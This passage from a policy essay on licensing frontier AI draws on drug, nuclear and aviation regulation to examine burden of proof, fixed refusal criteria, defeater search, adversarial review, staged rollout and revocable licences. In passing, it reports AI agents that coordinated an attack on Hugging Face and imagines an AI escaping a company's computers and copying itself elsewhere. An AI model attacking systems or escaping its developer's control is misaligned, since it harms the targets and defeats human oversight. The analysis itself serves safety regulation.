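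If nobody can justify a probability for the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then a developer can't justify one in ten million, and a safety case that depends on that figure is insufficient. The disagreement is then about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions, whereas drug and nuclear law puts it on the applicant. People accept that rule for drugs and reactors partly because both have killed people. A legislature that wanted the same rule for some AI models would need a reason to single them out, and the attack on Hugging Face is a better reason than a survey of forecasters.

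### Refusal criteria fixed in advance

A regulator can say before the tests which results will lead to refusal. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result later, when the applicant has spent a lot of money and customers are waiting.

The criteria should depend partly on how much the applicant stands to gain. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) suggests that the chance of approving a useless drug should be lower than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from a successful one. Suppose a trial costs £50 million and an approved drug earns £2 billion. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the company will earn £100 million on average from a £50 million trial, so it has a financial reason to test a drug it knows is useless. If the chance is 1 per cent, it will earn only £20 million on average, which is less than the trial costs.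 *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) also models how the threshold affects which companies apply.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months and list the safeguards each level requires. The levels, modeled on the categories for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

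Fixed criteria fail when nobody listed the danger, or when a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes. Meeting them should therefore be necessary for approval but not sufficient. Fixed criteria also fail if the organisation that sets them can change them during a review. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in the same month it was deciding how to handle Astra.

### A search for defeaters

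Reviewers can look for reasons to doubt a safety case and approve it only when the developer has answered them. At Carnegie Mellon University, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed a method for this called eliminative argumentation. It divides these reasons for doubt, or defeaters, into three kinds. The earthquake bearings under the Rolls-Royce reactor can illustrate them. The claim is that the bearings will still protect the building in year fifty, and the evidence is a set of load tests.

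| Kind of defeater | What it casts doubt on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Similar bearings failed in an earthquake elsewhere |
| Undermining | The evidence | The laboratory's instruments were badly calibrated |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The tests used new bearings, and old ones may stiffen |

Each kind of defeater needs a different answer. Recalibrating the instruments would resolve the second but not the third, which requires tests on aged bearings. Many of the gaps in earlier cases were undercutting defeaters. For example, De Havilland measured the life of its test fuselage correctly, but because of the overload, the result didn't apply to aircraft in service.

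Confidence in a safety case grows as the developer eliminates doubts, but the proportion eliminated can mislead. A case that has answered 19 doubts out of 20 may still be worthless if the last one is fatal. Under Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the test is therefore whether any remaining doubt could change the decision. Some minor doubts can stay open if somebody has assessed them and explained why they don't matter. This also prevents reviewers from raising objections indefinitely.

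Neither method helps with a doubt that nobody raises. The reviewers of thalidomide could have worked through every defeater they knew of and still missed the danger to the fetus. People who want the project to succeed may also raise only the doubts that are easy to answer.

### Independent adversarial review

One remedy is to assign outsiders to search for defeaters in the safety case, much as Clymer and colleagues proposed with their risk case. The outsiders succeed if they find a defeater that the developer can't answer, even if they don't show that the system will fail.

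The opposing team needs money, access and enough skilled people. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) notes that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top ratings. Private AI testers could face the same conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. A regulator could avoid part of this conflict by charging developers a fee and choosing the testers itself. Government staff wouldn't depend on developers for business, but Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and say that AI developers face nothing like that degree of oversight.

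Even well-paid opponents can miss the same problems as the developer, especially if both sides trained in the same few laboratories. Adding a specialist from another field, such as an aircraft safety engineer, might help more than adding another AI researcher.

### Staged exposure

A regulator can also approve a technology in small steps. New drugs go first to a few volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands. Since the TGN1412 disaster, one volunteer usually receives a risky drug before the others do.

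A regulator can use the rule of three to judge how much to expand use at each stage. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A next stage with ten times as many uses could therefore produce up to about 30 failures on average, compared with about six if it had twice as many. The regulator can reduce the harm further by stopping at the first failure, if failures show up quickly.

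Economists have studied staging in general terms. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a cap on how much a technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns from use and from the passage of time. In their model, this gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows, even if the company gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds that such limits should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a company's confidence alone wouldn't raise them. These models assume that the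 regulator can measure use and enforce limits on it, and they don't give a cap for any real technology.

Staging fails if harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. The Comets made hundreds of flights before their fuselages burst, so a month of trial flights would not have revealed the defect.

It also fails if small-scale use differs from full-scale use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages in a group of about 1,200, and a trial with five agents might not have revealed that behaviour. Lorica raises a similar doubt about proposals to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

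A small stage limits the loss only if the harm stays inside it. A trial of a new virus in one village could still start a pandemic, and an AI that escaped from one company's computers could copy itself elsewhere. In the earlier example, if an accident during the limited release could still kill a billion people rather than 100,000, the threshold would be one in a hundred million. This is ten times stricter than for the full release, because the limited release saves only 10 lives. If the first serious failure is also the catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the earlier stages give no usable warning.

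### Revocable licences

A regulator that can withdraw an approval can be more lenient at the start. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani compare prior approval, later withdrawal and liability for damage, and conclude that regulators who use prior approval should be lenient with it. That is reasonable as long as regulators find out about harm quickly, which requires companies to report incidents.

Drug regulation shows how slow this can be. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter and Ting cite a disputed memo in which an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003 to the drug. Doctors could easily miss the pattern because heart attacks are common in older people anyway. Regulators often ask for further studies after approval to find such harms,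 but Carpenter and Ezell report that for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

The evidence may arrive too late to act on easily. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early on, when they don't yet know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

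Under the B/L rule, a revocable licence becomes harder to revoke as people come to rely on the model. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and refusing a model before release would cause a loss of 1. The regulator should refuse the model if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. Three years later, hospitals and banks rely on the model, and withdrawing it would cause a loss of 100. The regulator should now withdraw it only if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. Evidence of a 1 per cent risk would have justified refusing the model but doesn't justify withdrawing it. A developer that expects this has a reason to win customers as fast as possible.

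Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can still correct once they are in use. A regulator could require hospitals and other critical users to keep a working alternative, which would make a technology easier to withdraw. It could also issue licences that expire unless the developer submits a new safety case, so the burden of proof stays with the developer. However, backups cost money, and companies may hesitate to invest in a product they could lose.

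Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government acted, and Anthropic could switch it off because it ran on computers the company controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can withdraw the model because anyone may have a copy. A regulator should therefore judge the release of weights by the standard for an irreversible decision, however small the first group of users.
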